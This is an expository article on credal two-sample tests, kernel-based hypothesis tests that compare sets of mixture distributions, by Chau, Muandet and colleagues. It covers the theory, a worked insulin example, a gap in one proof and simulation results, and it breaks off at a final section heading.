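# Credal two-sample tests: comparing sets of probability distributions, by Krikamol Muandet and colleagues

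## Comparing two populations when each is known through several data sources

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. For example, it can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. The usual test takes one sample from each population, but in many real comparisons the analyst has several data sources for each population and does not know how much weight to give each source.

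Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with insulin levels in Germany and China. An analyst at the World Health Organization wants to know whether the two countries differ, using measurements from several hospitals in each. Each hospital's patients have their own distribution of insulin levels, which is only a proxy for the national one. To run an ordinary test, the analyst must first pool each country's hospitals into one distribution. Pooling requires weights, but nobody knows how representative each hospital is, so the test result may depend on weights that the analyst chose arbitrarily.

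The paper proposes leaving the weights unspecified. The analyst considers every distribution that some weighting of the German hospitals could produce, does the same for the Chinese hospitals, and tests how the two sets relate. Each is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions, and here it consists of all weighted mixtures of a finite list of sources. Earlier researchers had defined distances between credal sets but had not built hypothesis tests that work from samples.

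Siu Lun Chau is the paper's first author and Krikamol Muandet its last, the position usually held by the head of the group in machine-learning papers. Both worked at Muandet's Rational Intelligence Lab at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Their co-authors were Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton of University College London and Dino Sejdinovic of the University of Adelaide. Muandet wrote his doctorate on kernel methods, according to CISPA, and the tests rely on those methods throughout. The five posted a first version in October 2024 under the title *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Ignorance*. Chau and colleagues had changed "Ignorance" to "Uncertainty" by the time they presented the work at AISTATS, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, in May 2025. The subject stayed the same, as the abstracts of both versions trace the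 uncertainty to the modeller's "partial ignorance".

### Why equal weights do not express ignorance

Insulin varies from patient to patient, and would still vary even if the analyst knew everything about the population. This variation is called aleatoric uncertainty, and a single probability distribution describes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case about which distribution is the right one for the country. Better experiments can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but a risk manager can only hedge against aleatoric uncertainty.

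Part of the analyst's epistemic uncertainty comes from having finitely many patients, and ordinary tests already allow for that. Another part comes from not knowing how much weight to give each hospital. A million more records from the same hospitals would show each hospital's distribution almost exactly, but they wouldn't determine the weights. On their conference poster, Chau and colleagues call this uncertainty about the weights "dataset uncertainty". Muandet described a similar problem in an interview with Theobald (2026), *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review*: if developers train a skin-cancer detector on one hospital's images and assume that these represent every patient, the system may be overconfident about people with other skin tones or pictures from other cameras.

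Chau and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of giving every hospital the same weight, because a uniform prior expresses indifference and not ignorance. Equal weights follow from the principle of indifference, under which possibilities are treated as equally probable when there are no grounds for preferring one to another. But an analyst who has studied all the hospitals and found them equally representative would choose the same weights as an analyst who knows nothing about them, so the weights don't show how much the analyst knows.

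Equal weights also depend on how someone happens to divide the possibilities. Dubois shows this with the question of life outside Earth. Asked to choose between "life" and "no life", an ignorant person who follows the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. Asked to choose among "animal life", "vegetal life only" and "no life", the same person gives each 1/3, so the probability of life rises to 2/3 although the person has learned nothing. Similarly, if one of two hospitals starts filing the records of its two sites separately, equal weighting raises its share from a half to two thirds.

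A more elaborate Bayesian approach puts a probability distribution, called a second-order distribution, over the candidate distributions. It works well when the analyst has information about the weights. Without such information, the earlier difficulty recurs at this second level. Chau and colleagues, citing Peter Walley's 1991 book, note that a uniform second-order distribution cannot separate true ignorance from certainty that belief is evenly spread. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Chau, 2026) describes second-order distributions and credal sets as the two common ways to model epistemic uncertainty in neural networks.

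The paper draws on philosophers who asked how a person's beliefs should follow objective chances to move from several known distributions to a set of mixtures. According to Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), someone who is sure that a coin has a given chance of landing heads, and who has no inside information about the toss, should believe in heads to exactly that degree. He calls this the Principal Principle. Lewis then considers a person who is unsure of the chance and believes to degree 27% that it is 50%, to degree 22% that it is 35%, and to degree 51% that it is 80%. This person's belief in heads should be the weighted average, 62%. If the three possible chances are replaced by three hospitals, the degrees of belief become the mixture weights. Without those weights, the weighted average could be anywhere from 35% to 80%.

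In *Objective Bayesianism*, Williamson argues that if the evidence establishes that the true chance function is in some set, a person's belief function should lie in the set's convex hull, which consists of its members and all their weighted mixtures. He adds that beliefs should be as non-committal as the evidence allows. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) explains that this second norm leads him to choose the function with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one. Chau and colleagues accept the convex hull but don't select a single function from it.

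Lewis and Williamson therefore both end with a single probability function, and the decision to keep the whole set owes more to Walley. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, argues that sets of probability measures can represent kinds of partial ignorance that more popular models, such as belief functions and possibility measures, cannot. He grants that sets may be too uninformative for some purposes. Wheeler (2012), in *Objective Bayesian calibration and the problem of non-convex evidence*, questions whether the set should be convex, raising cases in which the evidence rules out some mixtures.

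In symbols, let Y1, …, Yr be the source distributions on one side of the comparison. The mixture weights η1, …, ηr are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the credal set is

C_Y = { η1·Y1 + … + ηr·Yr, for every permitted choice of weights }.

The other population has sources X1, …, Xℓ, weights λ and credal set C_X. Listing one hospital's records as two identical sources does not change the credal set, because the possible mixtures stay the same.

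### The ordinary kernel two-sample test

The oldest two-sample tests, Student's t-test of 1908 and Welch's version of 1947, assume bell-shaped data and compare averages. They can miss a difference between two populations with the same average insulin level but different spreads. Later tests use ranks, distances or graphs to compare whole distributions without assuming a shape. The credal tests build on the kernel test, which Gretton and others developed from 2006 onwards. The kernel test needs few assumptions and also works on images, graphs and time series.

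A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two data points are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. At a distance of one bandwidth the score is about 0.61, and at three bandwidths it is about 0.01.

If one of the two points, x, stays fixed, the kernel becomes a function of the other, written k(x, ·). For the Gaussian kernel, this function is a smooth bump centred on x. The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average of these functions when x is drawn from P. It represents P as one point in a space of functions. The analyst estimates it from a sample by averaging the functions for the n observations.

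The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between two such points. The "maximum" in the name comes from an equivalent definition. Take all functions in the space whose norm is at most 1, compute each function's average under P and under Q, and find the largest gap between the two averages. That gap is the MMD. Its square has a convenient form that uses nothing but kernel scores:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)],

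where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E stands for the average. The formula adds the typical similarity within each population and subtracts twice the typical similarity across them. When P and Q are the same distribution, the terms cancel.

A zero MMD guarantees that P and Q are equal only if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that no two different distributions share a mean embedding. The Gaussian kernel has this property. With k(x, x′) = x·x′ on real numbers, the mean embedding depends only on the distribution's average, so two populations with equal averages but different spreads have an MMD of zero.

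Real samples almost never give an estimate of exactly zero, even when both come from one distribution. With n observations on each side, the usual unbiased estimate averages the quantity

k(xi, xj) + k(yi, yj) − k(xi, yj) − k(xj, yi)

over all pairs of different indices i and j. The analyst then needs a threshold above which an estimate counts as evidence of a difference. A permutation test finds one by shuffling. The analyst puts all observations into one pool, deals them out at random into two groups of the original sizes, computes the estimate again, and repeats this many times. If the null hypothesis is true and the two samples do come from one distribution, the original division is just one more random deal, and its estimate should look like the rest. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the original estimate is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

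A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and the level of a test is the highest Type I error rate allowed, here 0.05. Shuffling keeps the ordinary test's Type I error rate within that level at any sample size. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis.

This guarantee covers the two distributions that the analyst compares. If the analyst has pooled data from several hospitals, it covers the pooled distributions but does not protect against a bad choice of weights.

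### How the weights can decide the result

In an invented example, laboratories report insulin as low, normal or high. Two Chinese hospitals have the distributions Y1 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and Y2 = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Germany has a single trusted survey, with the distribution X = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

If the kernel is 1 when two outcomes match and 0 when they do not, the average score of two independent draws is the probability that they match. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, which is squared Euclidean distance. The kernel is characteristic on these three outcomes because the mean embedding is the list of their probabilities.

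An analyst who pools the Chinese hospitals at 75:25 gets (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The differences from X are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the squared MMD is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With enough data, the ordinary test will almost certainly detect this difference. An analyst who pools at 50:50 gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which equals X, so the squared MMD is 0. The two analysts reach opposite conclusions about the two countries from the same hospital data. Larger samples make this disagreement more likely, because they raise the power of the test at 75:25 while the squared MMD at 50:50 stays at zero.

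Suppose the German survey had given X′ = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) instead. Both Chinese hospitals report high insulin in 20% of patients, so every mixture of them does too, and none can match the 40% in X′. The nearest mixture is 50:50, at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06.

| Weights on Y1 and Y2 | Pooled distribution | Squared MMD from X | Squared MMD from X′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:0 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
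| 75:25 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 50:50 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0.06 |
| 25:75 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0:100 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The difference from X depends on the weights, but the difference from X′ remains under any weights. Given enough data, an ordinary test with weights of 75:25 would reject equality in both cases, so the analyst could not tell from the rejection whether the difference depended on the weights.

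Equal weighting matches X here only because the records come in two files. If the second hospital reports its two sites separately, and both have the distribution Y2, equal weights on the three files amount to a 33:67 pooling. The squared MMD from X is then about 0.009, and a large enough sample would again show a difference. Choosing the mixture with the greatest entropy, following Williamson's norm, gives the 50:50 mixture however the records are divided into files. But it also commits the analyst to one distribution for China, even though the hospital data do not determine which one is correct.

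### Four hypotheses about two credal sets

Two distributions are either equal or different, but two sets of distributions can be related in more ways. Chau and colleagues define a null hypothesis and a test for each of four relations.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | X ∈ C_Y | Could some weighting of the Y sources produce this one distribution? |
| Inclusion | C_X ⊆ C_Y | Can the Y sources reproduce every mixture of the X sources? |
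| Equality | C_X = C_Y | Do the two groups of sources allow exactly the same distributions? |
| Plausibility | C_X ∩ C_Y ≠ ∅ | Is there any weighting of each side that makes the two populations match? |

The specification test applies to the German survey above. The test's null hypothesis is true for X, which the 50:50 mixture reproduces, and false for X′. The analyst does not supply the weights, so the test has to estimate suitable ones from part of the data. The test can check whether a group of sources can account for a target population, and also whether a distribution is a mixture of known components.

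The other three relations apply when Germany also has several hospitals. Suppose it has two, with distributions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). Both are mixtures of Y1 and Y2, at 75:25 and 25:75, so the whole German set lies inside the Chinese one and inclusion holds. Equality fails because no weighting of the German hospitals gives Y1. The German sources allow fewer distributions, and in that sense there is less epistemic uncertainty about Germany. Chau and colleagues offer the inclusion test as a way to compare epistemic uncertainty without measuring it numerically, since researchers have not agreed on how to quantify it for a credal set. Like any ordering based on inclusion, the test does not rank two sets when neither contains the other.

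Equality, the most demanding of the four hypotheses, requires the two groups of sources to support the same state of belief, meaning that every mixture of distributions from one group is also a mixture of distributions from the other. Muandet and colleagues suggest in their poster using it to test for a treatment effect when the evidence on both sides is ambiguous.

Plausibility is a much weaker condition. If the two German hospitals have the distributions X and X′, the German set is the line from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). This set meets the Chinese set only at X, but one shared point is enough to make the null hypothesis true. If X is replaced by (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the overlap disappears, because every German mixture now has at least 40% of patients in the high category and every Chinese mixture has 20%. For the World Health Organization's question, a rejection of plausibility is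 the strongest finding available, because it means the countries differ however the hospitals are weighted. A failure to reject is weak evidence of similarity, since it means only that the data do not rule out some pair of weightings under which the populations match. Chau and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate further and resolve the ambiguity.

The hypotheses about pairs of sets are nested, because equal sets include one another and a set that lies inside another also overlaps it. Evidence against overlap is therefore also evidence against inclusion and equality, but evidence against equality does not rule out inclusion or overlap. Chau and colleagues prove that each test is valid on its own, and note that an analyst could run several together with the usual corrections for multiple testing.

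When each side has only one source, the four hypotheses become the same. The only permitted weight is 1, so C_X contains only X and C_Y contains only Y. The hypotheses are then that X belongs to {Y}, that {X} lies inside {Y}, that the two sets are equal, and that they overlap, and each is true exactly when X = Y. This is the null hypothesis of the ordinary two-sample test, which is therefore a special case of the credal tests.

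## How the tests are built and what is proved about them

A permutation test relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the pooled records does not change their joint distribution when the null hypothesis is true. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this property to show that a related kernel test has exactly the permitted level for any two sample sizes. The credal null hypotheses, however, can be true when the pooled records are not exchangeable. In the three-outcome example, the null hypothesis of the specification test is true for the German survey X, yet 60% of patients at the first Chinese hospital have low insulin, against 40% in the German survey. Shuffling these two sets of records together would produce groups with different distributions from the original ones.

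A distance between credal sets could also serve as the test statistic. For inclusion, the analyst would find how far each mixture of the X sources lies from its nearest Y mixture, and take the largest of those distances. Chau and colleagues prove that this quantity is zero exactly when inclusion holds. Without exchangeability, however, they found it hard to work out how its estimate varies under the null hypothesis, which is needed to set the test's threshold.

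Muandet and colleagues turn the credal question into an ordinary two-sample question with unknown mixture weights. X belongs to C_Y exactly when some weights η0 make the mixture of the Y sources equal to X. If the analyst knew η0, an ordinary permutation test could compare X with that mixture. The weights are a nuisance parameter, an unknown that the test must estimate although it is not the object of interest.

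### The specification test, step by step

The analyst first splits the n records from each source into an estimation sample of n_e records, for fitting the weights, and a test sample of n_t records. If the analyst used the same records for both, the mixture would be tuned to chance features of the data used to judge it. Chau and colleagues study that shortcut separately and call it "double-dipping".

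The second step is to fit the weights, which they call epistemic alignment. It uses the kernel credal discrepancy, which is the squared MMD between a mixture of X sources and a mixture of Y sources, written as a function of the weights:

L(λ, η) = λᵀM_XX λ − 2λᵀM_XY η + ηᵀM_YY η.

Here λ and η are columns of weights, and ᵀ turns a column into a row. The entry in row i and column j of the matrix M_XY is the average kernel score between a record from Xi and a record from Yj. M_XX and M_YY hold the same averages for pairs of X sources and pairs of Y sources. The formula works because the mean embedding of a mixture is the same mixture of the sources' mean embeddings. Once the analyst has the average scores, evaluating another set of weights takes little arithmetic.

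The specification test has a single X source, so λ = 1 and only η remains to be fitted. In the three-outcome example M_XX is 0.36, both entries of M_XY are 0.36, and M_YY has 0.44 on the diagonal and 0.28 elsewhere. If η1 is the weight on the first hospital, the discrepancy simplifies to

L = 0.32·(η1 − 0.5)²,

which is 0 at 50:50 and 0.02 at 75:25, as before. With real data the analyst estimates the average scores from the estimation samples and minimises L over all non-negative weights that sum to one. L is a convex quadratic function of η, so a standard solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

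Next, the analyst draws n_t records from the fitted mixture. For each one, the analyst picks a hospital at random, with the fitted weights as probabilities, and takes an unused record from that hospital's test sample. Because this is drawing without replacement, no patient appears twice, and the records behave like independent draws from the mixture. Each test sample holds n_t records, so a hospital cannot run out even if it has all the weight. In a similar two-stage test of whether data fit a family of models, Key and co-authors could generate as many new observations as they liked, whereas the analyst here has only the records that the hospitals collected.

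The last step applies the ordinary permutation test to the n_t redrawn records and the n_t test records from X. If the test rejects, the analyst concludes that no weighting of the Y sources gives X.

### From specification to the other three tests

The inclusion test uses the specification test to check whether each of the ℓ sources of X lies in C_Y, and rejects inclusion if any of these tests rejects. Testing only the sources is enough because C_Y is convex, so if it contains every source, it also contains every mixture of them.

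Running several tests gives more chances of a false rejection, so each of the ℓ tests runs at level α/ℓ, where α is the level of the whole procedure. When inclusion is true, the probability that at least one test rejects is at most the sum of their levels, ℓ·(α/ℓ) = α. This Bonferroni correction is valid even though all the tests use the same Y records.

To test equality, the analyst runs the inclusion test in both directions, each at level α/2. With α = 0.05 and two hospitals in each country, this takes four specification tests at level 0.0125. With ten hospitals in each, it takes twenty tests at level 0.0025, so a difference in any single source must be larger, or the samples bigger, for the test to detect it.

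The plausibility test needs only one permutation test, with no correction for multiple tests, but the analyst has to fit weights for both credal sets. The analyst minimises L over λ and η together to find the closest pair of mixtures, draws n_t records from each fitted mixture, and compares the two samples.

### Why the test sample must be relatively small

Even when the credal null hypothesis is true, the fitted weights are never exactly right, so the permutation test compares two distributions that differ slightly. The error in the weights and the resulting MMD between X and the fitted mixture are both of order 1/√n_e. The test can detect an MMD of order 1/√n_t. If n_t grows as fast as n_e, the fitting error shrinks, but the smallest MMD the test can detect shrinks at the same rate.

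The three-outcome example, which gives a rough idea of the sizes, has an MMD equal to the square root of L, or about 0.57 times the error in η1. If this error is exactly 1/√n_e, the MMD is about 0.57/√n_e.

| n_e | n_t | MMD left by the fitting error | Detectable MMD, taken as 1/√n_t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.028 | 0.050 | 0.57 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 | 0.57 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.028 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
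| 40,000 | 200 | 0.0028 | 0.071 | 0.04 |

Under an even split, more data does not change the ratio, and the rate of false rejections can stay above the permitted level however much the analyst collects. The ratio falls towards zero only if n_t/n_e does. Chau and colleagues call a split with this property adaptive splitting, and their poster gives n_t = √n_e and n_t = n_e^(1/3) as examples.

*Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) gives a similar condition for another kernel test that splits its data. The bias from estimating nuisance quantities must be smaller than order 1/√m, where m is the size of each test half. That bias is at most the product of two estimation errors, so each error may shrink more slowly than 1/√m. The credal test has a single error of order 1/√n_e and no second factor to reduce it, so the analyst has to control it by choosing how to split the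 data.

### What Theorem 5 guarantees

Theorem 5 of Chau and colleagues makes this reasoning precise for the specification test, whose statistic is the estimated squared MMD multiplied by n_t. Under the null hypothesis, using fitted weights instead of the true ones changes the statistic by an amount of order √(n_t/n_e).

A short expansion shows where the order comes from. The embeddings of the two test samples differ by a random error e, of size about 1/√n_t, and by a shift b, of size about 1/√n_e, which the misfitted weights cause. The statistic is then

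n_t·‖e + b‖² = n_t·‖e‖² + 2n_t·⟨e, b⟩ + n_t·‖b‖²,

where ⟨e, b⟩ is the inner product. With perfect weights only the first term would remain. The second is at most of order n_t·(1/√n_t)·(1/√n_e) = √(n_t/n_e). The third is of order n_t/n_e, which is smaller still when n_t is less than n_e.

If n_t/n_e tends to zero, both extra terms vanish and the statistic has the same limiting distribution as when the weights are known, which is a weighted sum of squared normal variables. The Type I error rate then approaches the permitted level. An earlier method by Brück and co-authors uses a different statistic with a normal limiting distribution, and takes its threshold from that distribution instead of from shuffling.

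The theorem also covers a fixed alternative, in which X lies outside C_Y and the distributions stay the same as the samples grow. The statistic then increases without bound, and the probability of rejection tends to one. For the German survey X′, whose squared MMD from the nearest Chinese mixture is 0.06, the statistic is around 6 when n_t is 100 and around 60 when n_t is 1,000.

Both guarantees are asymptotic, so unlike the guarantee for the ordinary permutation test, they don't specify how many records are enough for a particular application. The uneven split also reduces power, because the statistic grows with n_t, not n. With n_t = √n_e, a hospital that supplies 10,100 records contributes 10,000 to the fitting and only 100 to the test.

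### The assumptions behind the theorem

Assumption 1 requires the sources that generate a credal set to be linearly independent, so none of them can be a weighted combination of the others, even with negative weights. Two sources with the same distribution violate it, because the analyst can shift weight from one to the other without changing the mixture. Chau and colleagues report that the tests remain valid in such cases. That makes sense, because the permutation test depends on the fitted mixture, not on which of several equivalent weightings produced it. Assumption 2 requires a continuous, bounded, positive definite and characteristic kernel, and the Gaussian kernel qualifies.

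Assumption 3 is much stronger. Once n_t is large enough, the squared MMD between the redrawn samples must be a continuous function of the weights, and differentiable away from the edges. The difference between its gradient and the gradient of L must also be no larger than a constant times the difference between the two functions.

A direct calculation from the paper shows that the redrawing procedure does not produce such a function. Suppose the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 for each redrawn record and uses the first hospital whenever u is below η1. If these random numbers are held fixed, the squared MMD changes only when η1 passes one of them. A record from one hospital then replaces a record from the other, and the squared MMD jumps. Its graph is a staircase with slope zero on every step, whereas the true discrepancy, 0.32·(η1 − 0.5)², has a slope of 0.16 at η1 = 0.75.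 As n_t grows, the staircase gets closer to the curve, but the difference between the slopes stays at 0.16, so the assumption fails.

The limit in Theorem 5 probably holds without this assumption. Given the estimation sample, the fitted weights are fixed, so the redrawn records are independent draws from one fixed mixture. The expansion above then requires only that this mixture be within order 1/√n_e of X. Completing this proof would still require a central limit theorem for a mixture that changes slightly as n_e grows.

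In Proposition 9 of their appendix, Chau and colleagues also set the gradient of the estimated discrepancy to zero at the fitted weights. A minimum over mixture weights need not satisfy that equation. For example, if X equals the first hospital's distribution, sampling noise can put the unrestricted minimum at weights of 1.02 and −0.02. Because weights cannot be negative, the fitted weights are then 1 and 0, where the gradient is not zero. The bound on the fitted mixtures derived below does not use gradients, so it avoids this difficulty too.

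### A gap in the proof for plausibility

Theorem 6 is the counterpart of Theorem 5 for the plausibility test, and its printed proof has a more serious problem. The argument below is calculated directly from the March 2025 revision of the paper and is not a published criticism. The conference's online record of the paper lists no correction.

Chau and colleagues make a minor error in describing L as "not jointly convex" in λ and η. L is jointly convex because it is the squared length of the difference between the embeddings of the two mixtures, and that difference is a linear function of the pair (λ, η). Squared length is convex, and it remains convex when its argument is a linear function. Every local minimum of the joint fitting problem is therefore a global one, which helps the analyst.

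The serious problem is Assumption 4, which requires the matrix

S = M_XX − M_XY M_YY⁻¹ M_YX

to be positive definite, so that vᵀSv is greater than zero for every non-zero column v. For mixture weights λ, the number λᵀSλ is the squared distance from that X mixture to the nearest linear combination of the Y sources, with any weights allowed. If the two credal sets overlap, some X mixture equals some Y mixture. Its distance is zero, so λᵀSλ = 0 and S is not positive definite. Assumption 4 can therefore hold only when the null hypothesis of plausibility is false.

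With the single German survey X, the matrix S is one number. The product M_YY⁻¹M_YX gives the weights 0.5 and 0.5, and multiplying these by the entries of M_XY gives 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, so S = 0.36 − 0.36 = 0. For X′, which no Chinese mixture matches, the same calculation gives about 0.34 − 0.284 = 0.056. Although the assumption holds for X′, where a rejection would be correct, it fails for X, where the proof is supposed to show that false rejections are limited. It also fails in Chau and colleagues' simulations of overlapping sets, because the two sets share source distributions.

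The printed proof therefore does not cover the null hypothesis it is meant to address. This gap does not make the plausibility test invalid, and a simpler argument recovers the rate at which the fitting error shrinks. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated mean embedding of any source. For a bounded kernel, ε is of order 1/√n_e. Estimation error then changes the distance between any X mixture and any Y mixture by at most 2ε.

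When the sets overlap, some pair of mixtures matches exactly, and its estimated distance is at most 2ε. The fitted pair minimises the estimated distance, so its estimated distance is also at most 2ε. Its true distance exceeds this estimate by at most another 2ε, so the two fitted mixtures lie within 4ε of each other in MMD, which is again of order 1/√n_e. The argument involves no matrix inversion and doesn't require the sources to be linearly independent. With λ = 1, it also applies to the specification test. The reason for keeping n_t small relative to n_e also applies to the plausibility test.

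It does not restore all of Theorem 6. When the whole German set lies inside the Chinese one, as in the earlier inclusion example, there are infinitely many correct pairs of weights, and the fitted pair may keep moving among them as the data grow. The limiting distribution of the statistic depends on the mixture, so "the same limit as with known weights" no longer identifies a single distribution. A full proof would have to show that the permutation threshold works for whichever pair is fitted. This is plausible, because the analyst computes the threshold from the same redrawn samples as the statistic, but the bound on the distance does not prove it.

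## What the simulations found

Theorem 5 describes only the limit of very large samples, and the printed proof for the plausibility test has a gap. Chau and colleagues ran the tests on artificial data to see how often they err at ordinary sample sizes. The researchers chose every distribution themselves, so they knew whether each null hypothesis was true and could count the errors.

### Gaussian sources and heavy-tailed sources

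In the main experiments, the Y side has three sources, G1, G2 and G3. Each is a ten-dimensional Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction and its mean at a random point on a sphere of radius 1. To make the null hypothesis false, the experiments use a second set of sources, T1, T2 and T3, which are Student's t distributions with three degrees of freedom. They have the same means as the Gaussians but much heavier tails.

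| Test | X side when the null hypothesis is true | X side when it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | One random mixture of G1, G2 and G3 | One random mixture of T1, T2 and T3 |
| Inclusion | Three random mixtures of G1, G2 and G3 | Three random mixtures of T1, T2 and T3 |
| Equality | G1, G2 and G3 | T1, T2 and T3 |
| Plausibility | G1, G2 and T3 | T1, T2 and T3 |

The computer draws the weights for a random mixture uniformly from all permitted weights. No weighting of the Gaussians can match a mixture of the t distributions, because Gaussian tails are too thin. But the two kinds of mixture can have the same mean, so a test that compared only means could miss the difference.

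In every row, the false case is extreme because the two credal sets have no distribution in common. Equality is also false when one set lies strictly inside the other, as the German set did in the earlier inclusion example. The main experiments do not measure how well the equality test detects this subtler difference.

All the tests run at level 0.05 and use a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between records. The permutation tests use 500 shuffles to set their thresholds. Chau and colleagues repeat each experiment 500 times and report the share of repetitions in which the test rejects. If a test's true rejection rate is 5%, the measured rate will usually fall between 3% and 7%. So 500 repetitions are enough to identify a test that rejects 14% of true null hypotheses, but not to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%.

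### How many records the split leaves for testing

To keep the test sample relatively small, Chau and colleagues control the split with a number β between 0 and 1 and the rule

n_t/n_e = n_e^(−β), with n_t + n_e = n.

Setting β = 0 divides the records evenly. With any larger β the ratio falls towards zero as the data grow, which is what Theorem 5 requires. The paper's appendix includes an algorithm for solving the rule, but the printed version has the sign of β reversed. An analyst who followed it literally would use more records for testing than for fitting. The correct rule gives these numbers for 3,000 records per source:

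| β | Records for fitting | Records for testing | Ratio n_t/n_e | Growth in n_e needed to halve the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | 2,046 | 954 | 0.47 | 1,024 times |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 520 | 0.21 | 32 times |
| 1/4 | 2,632 | 368 | 0.14 | 16 times |
| 1/3 | 2,801 | 199 | 0.07 | 8 times |
| 1/2 | 2,946 | 54 | 0.02 | 4 times |

The main experiments set β to 0, 1/4 and 1/3. At β = 1/4, the analyst uses about 88% of the records to fit the weights and the remaining 368 for the test. The square-root split that Chau and colleagues suggest on their poster corresponds to β = 1/2 and leaves only 54 for the test.

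### False rejections

With an even split, the specification, equality and plausibility tests all reject true null hypotheses too often, and they still do so as the samples grow, as the theory predicts. In one illustration of the plausibility test, the false rejection rate was 0.14 with the even split, nearly three times the permitted level, and 0.04 with β = 1/3.

Only the inclusion test stays within the significance level when the data are split evenly. Chau and colleagues suggest that the Bonferroni correction may be the reason, since it tends to make a test cautious. This explanation seems incomplete, because the equality test applies the same correction to six component tests, compared with three for inclusion, and still rejects too often. The inclusion result is therefore not a good reason to split the data evenly.

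With β = 1/4 or 1/3, the rejection rates of all four tests are slightly above 0.05 in small samples and fall to about 0.05 as the samples grow. Theorem 5 predicts this for the specification test. For the other tests, the simulations cover two situations that the printed proofs handle badly.

In the equality experiment, when the null hypothesis is true, each X source is identical to one of the Y sources, so the correct weights are 1 for that source and 0 for the others. These weights lie at a corner of the set of possible weights, where the gradient argument in the paper's appendix can fail, but the simulated error rate still settles at the permitted level.

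The other case arises in the plausibility experiment, where the two sides share G1 and G2, so infinitely many pairs of weights are correct. The bound on the fitting error does not settle this case. The test still behaved well, which is the best available evidence that the gap is in the printed proof and not in the test. But the experiment covers only one family of distributions, so it cannot replace a proof that covers all of them.

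### Power, and two rival tests

When the null hypothesis is false, the even split rejects most often in all four experiments. It has more records for testing, but Chau and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to its tendency to reject too often in general. A test that rejects too readily will also detect more real differences, so its higher rejection rate is not a fair measure of power. Among the tests that reach the permitted level, β = 1/4 has the most power, consistently more than β = 1/3, which leaves about half as many records for testing.

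For comparison, Chau and colleagues adapted two tests from *Distribution free tests for model selection based on maximum mean discrepancy* (Brück, Fermanian and Min, 2024). Those tests check whether data fit a parametric model whose parameters have to be estimated, such as a Gaussian with unknown mean. The adapted versions estimate mixture weights instead of model parameters, using the same fitting step as the credal tests.

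Brück and colleagues address the problem that made the split necessary. In their example, the analyst fits the mean of a Gaussian to a sample and then compares the fitted Gaussian with that sample. The estimation error changes the limiting distribution of the MMD statistic, and a larger sample does not remove the effect. They change the statistic so that the error no longer has this effect.

The usual estimate of the squared MMD uses every record to compute similarities both within and across groups. When the two distributions are equal, most of the random variation in these terms cancels, leaving noise of order 1/n. Brück and colleagues build a second estimate that uses odd-numbered records for the within-group similarities and even-numbered records for the cross-group similarities. The variation then doesn't cancel, so the noise is of order 1/√n. Dividing this estimate by an estimated standard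 deviation, called studentising, gives a statistic that is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, so the analyst doesn't need to shuffle the records. Chau and colleagues call this test MMDQ.

The added noise lets MMDQ use all n records for both fitting and testing, but it also makes real differences between the populations harder to detect. Misfitted weights shift the squared MMD by an amount of order 1/n, which is negligible beside noise of order 1/√n. A real difference also has to stand out from that noise. With 3,000 records, 1/√n is about 0.018. A permutation test with 368 records can detect a squared MMD of order 1/368, or about 0.0027, which is roughly a seventh as large. The permutation test can therefore have more power with an eighth of the records, although these figures ignore constants that depend on the distributions and the kernel.

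The same arithmetic shows the problem with making the test sample too small. Under the square-root split, 1/n_t is also about 0.018, so the credal test would lose most of its advantage over MMDQ.

The second competing test, MMDQ*, is designed to recover the lost power. It adds a small multiple of the noisy estimate to the usual one, and the multiple shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. This adds enough noise for the threshold to come from a normal distribution, while in principle keeping most of the power of the usual estimate.

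In the simulations, MMDQ's error rate approaches the permitted rate much as those of the credal tests with β = 1/4 and 1/3 do. MMDQ* rejects true null hypotheses far less often than the permitted 5%. Both have less power than the credal tests, even though they use all the records for testing. These results support the claim that the permutation approach improves on existing methods for these four problems. They don't show which approach is better for the parametric models that Brück and colleagues had in mind, where the analyst can often generate as many observations from the fitted model as needed.

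### More sources, gentler splits and handwritten digits

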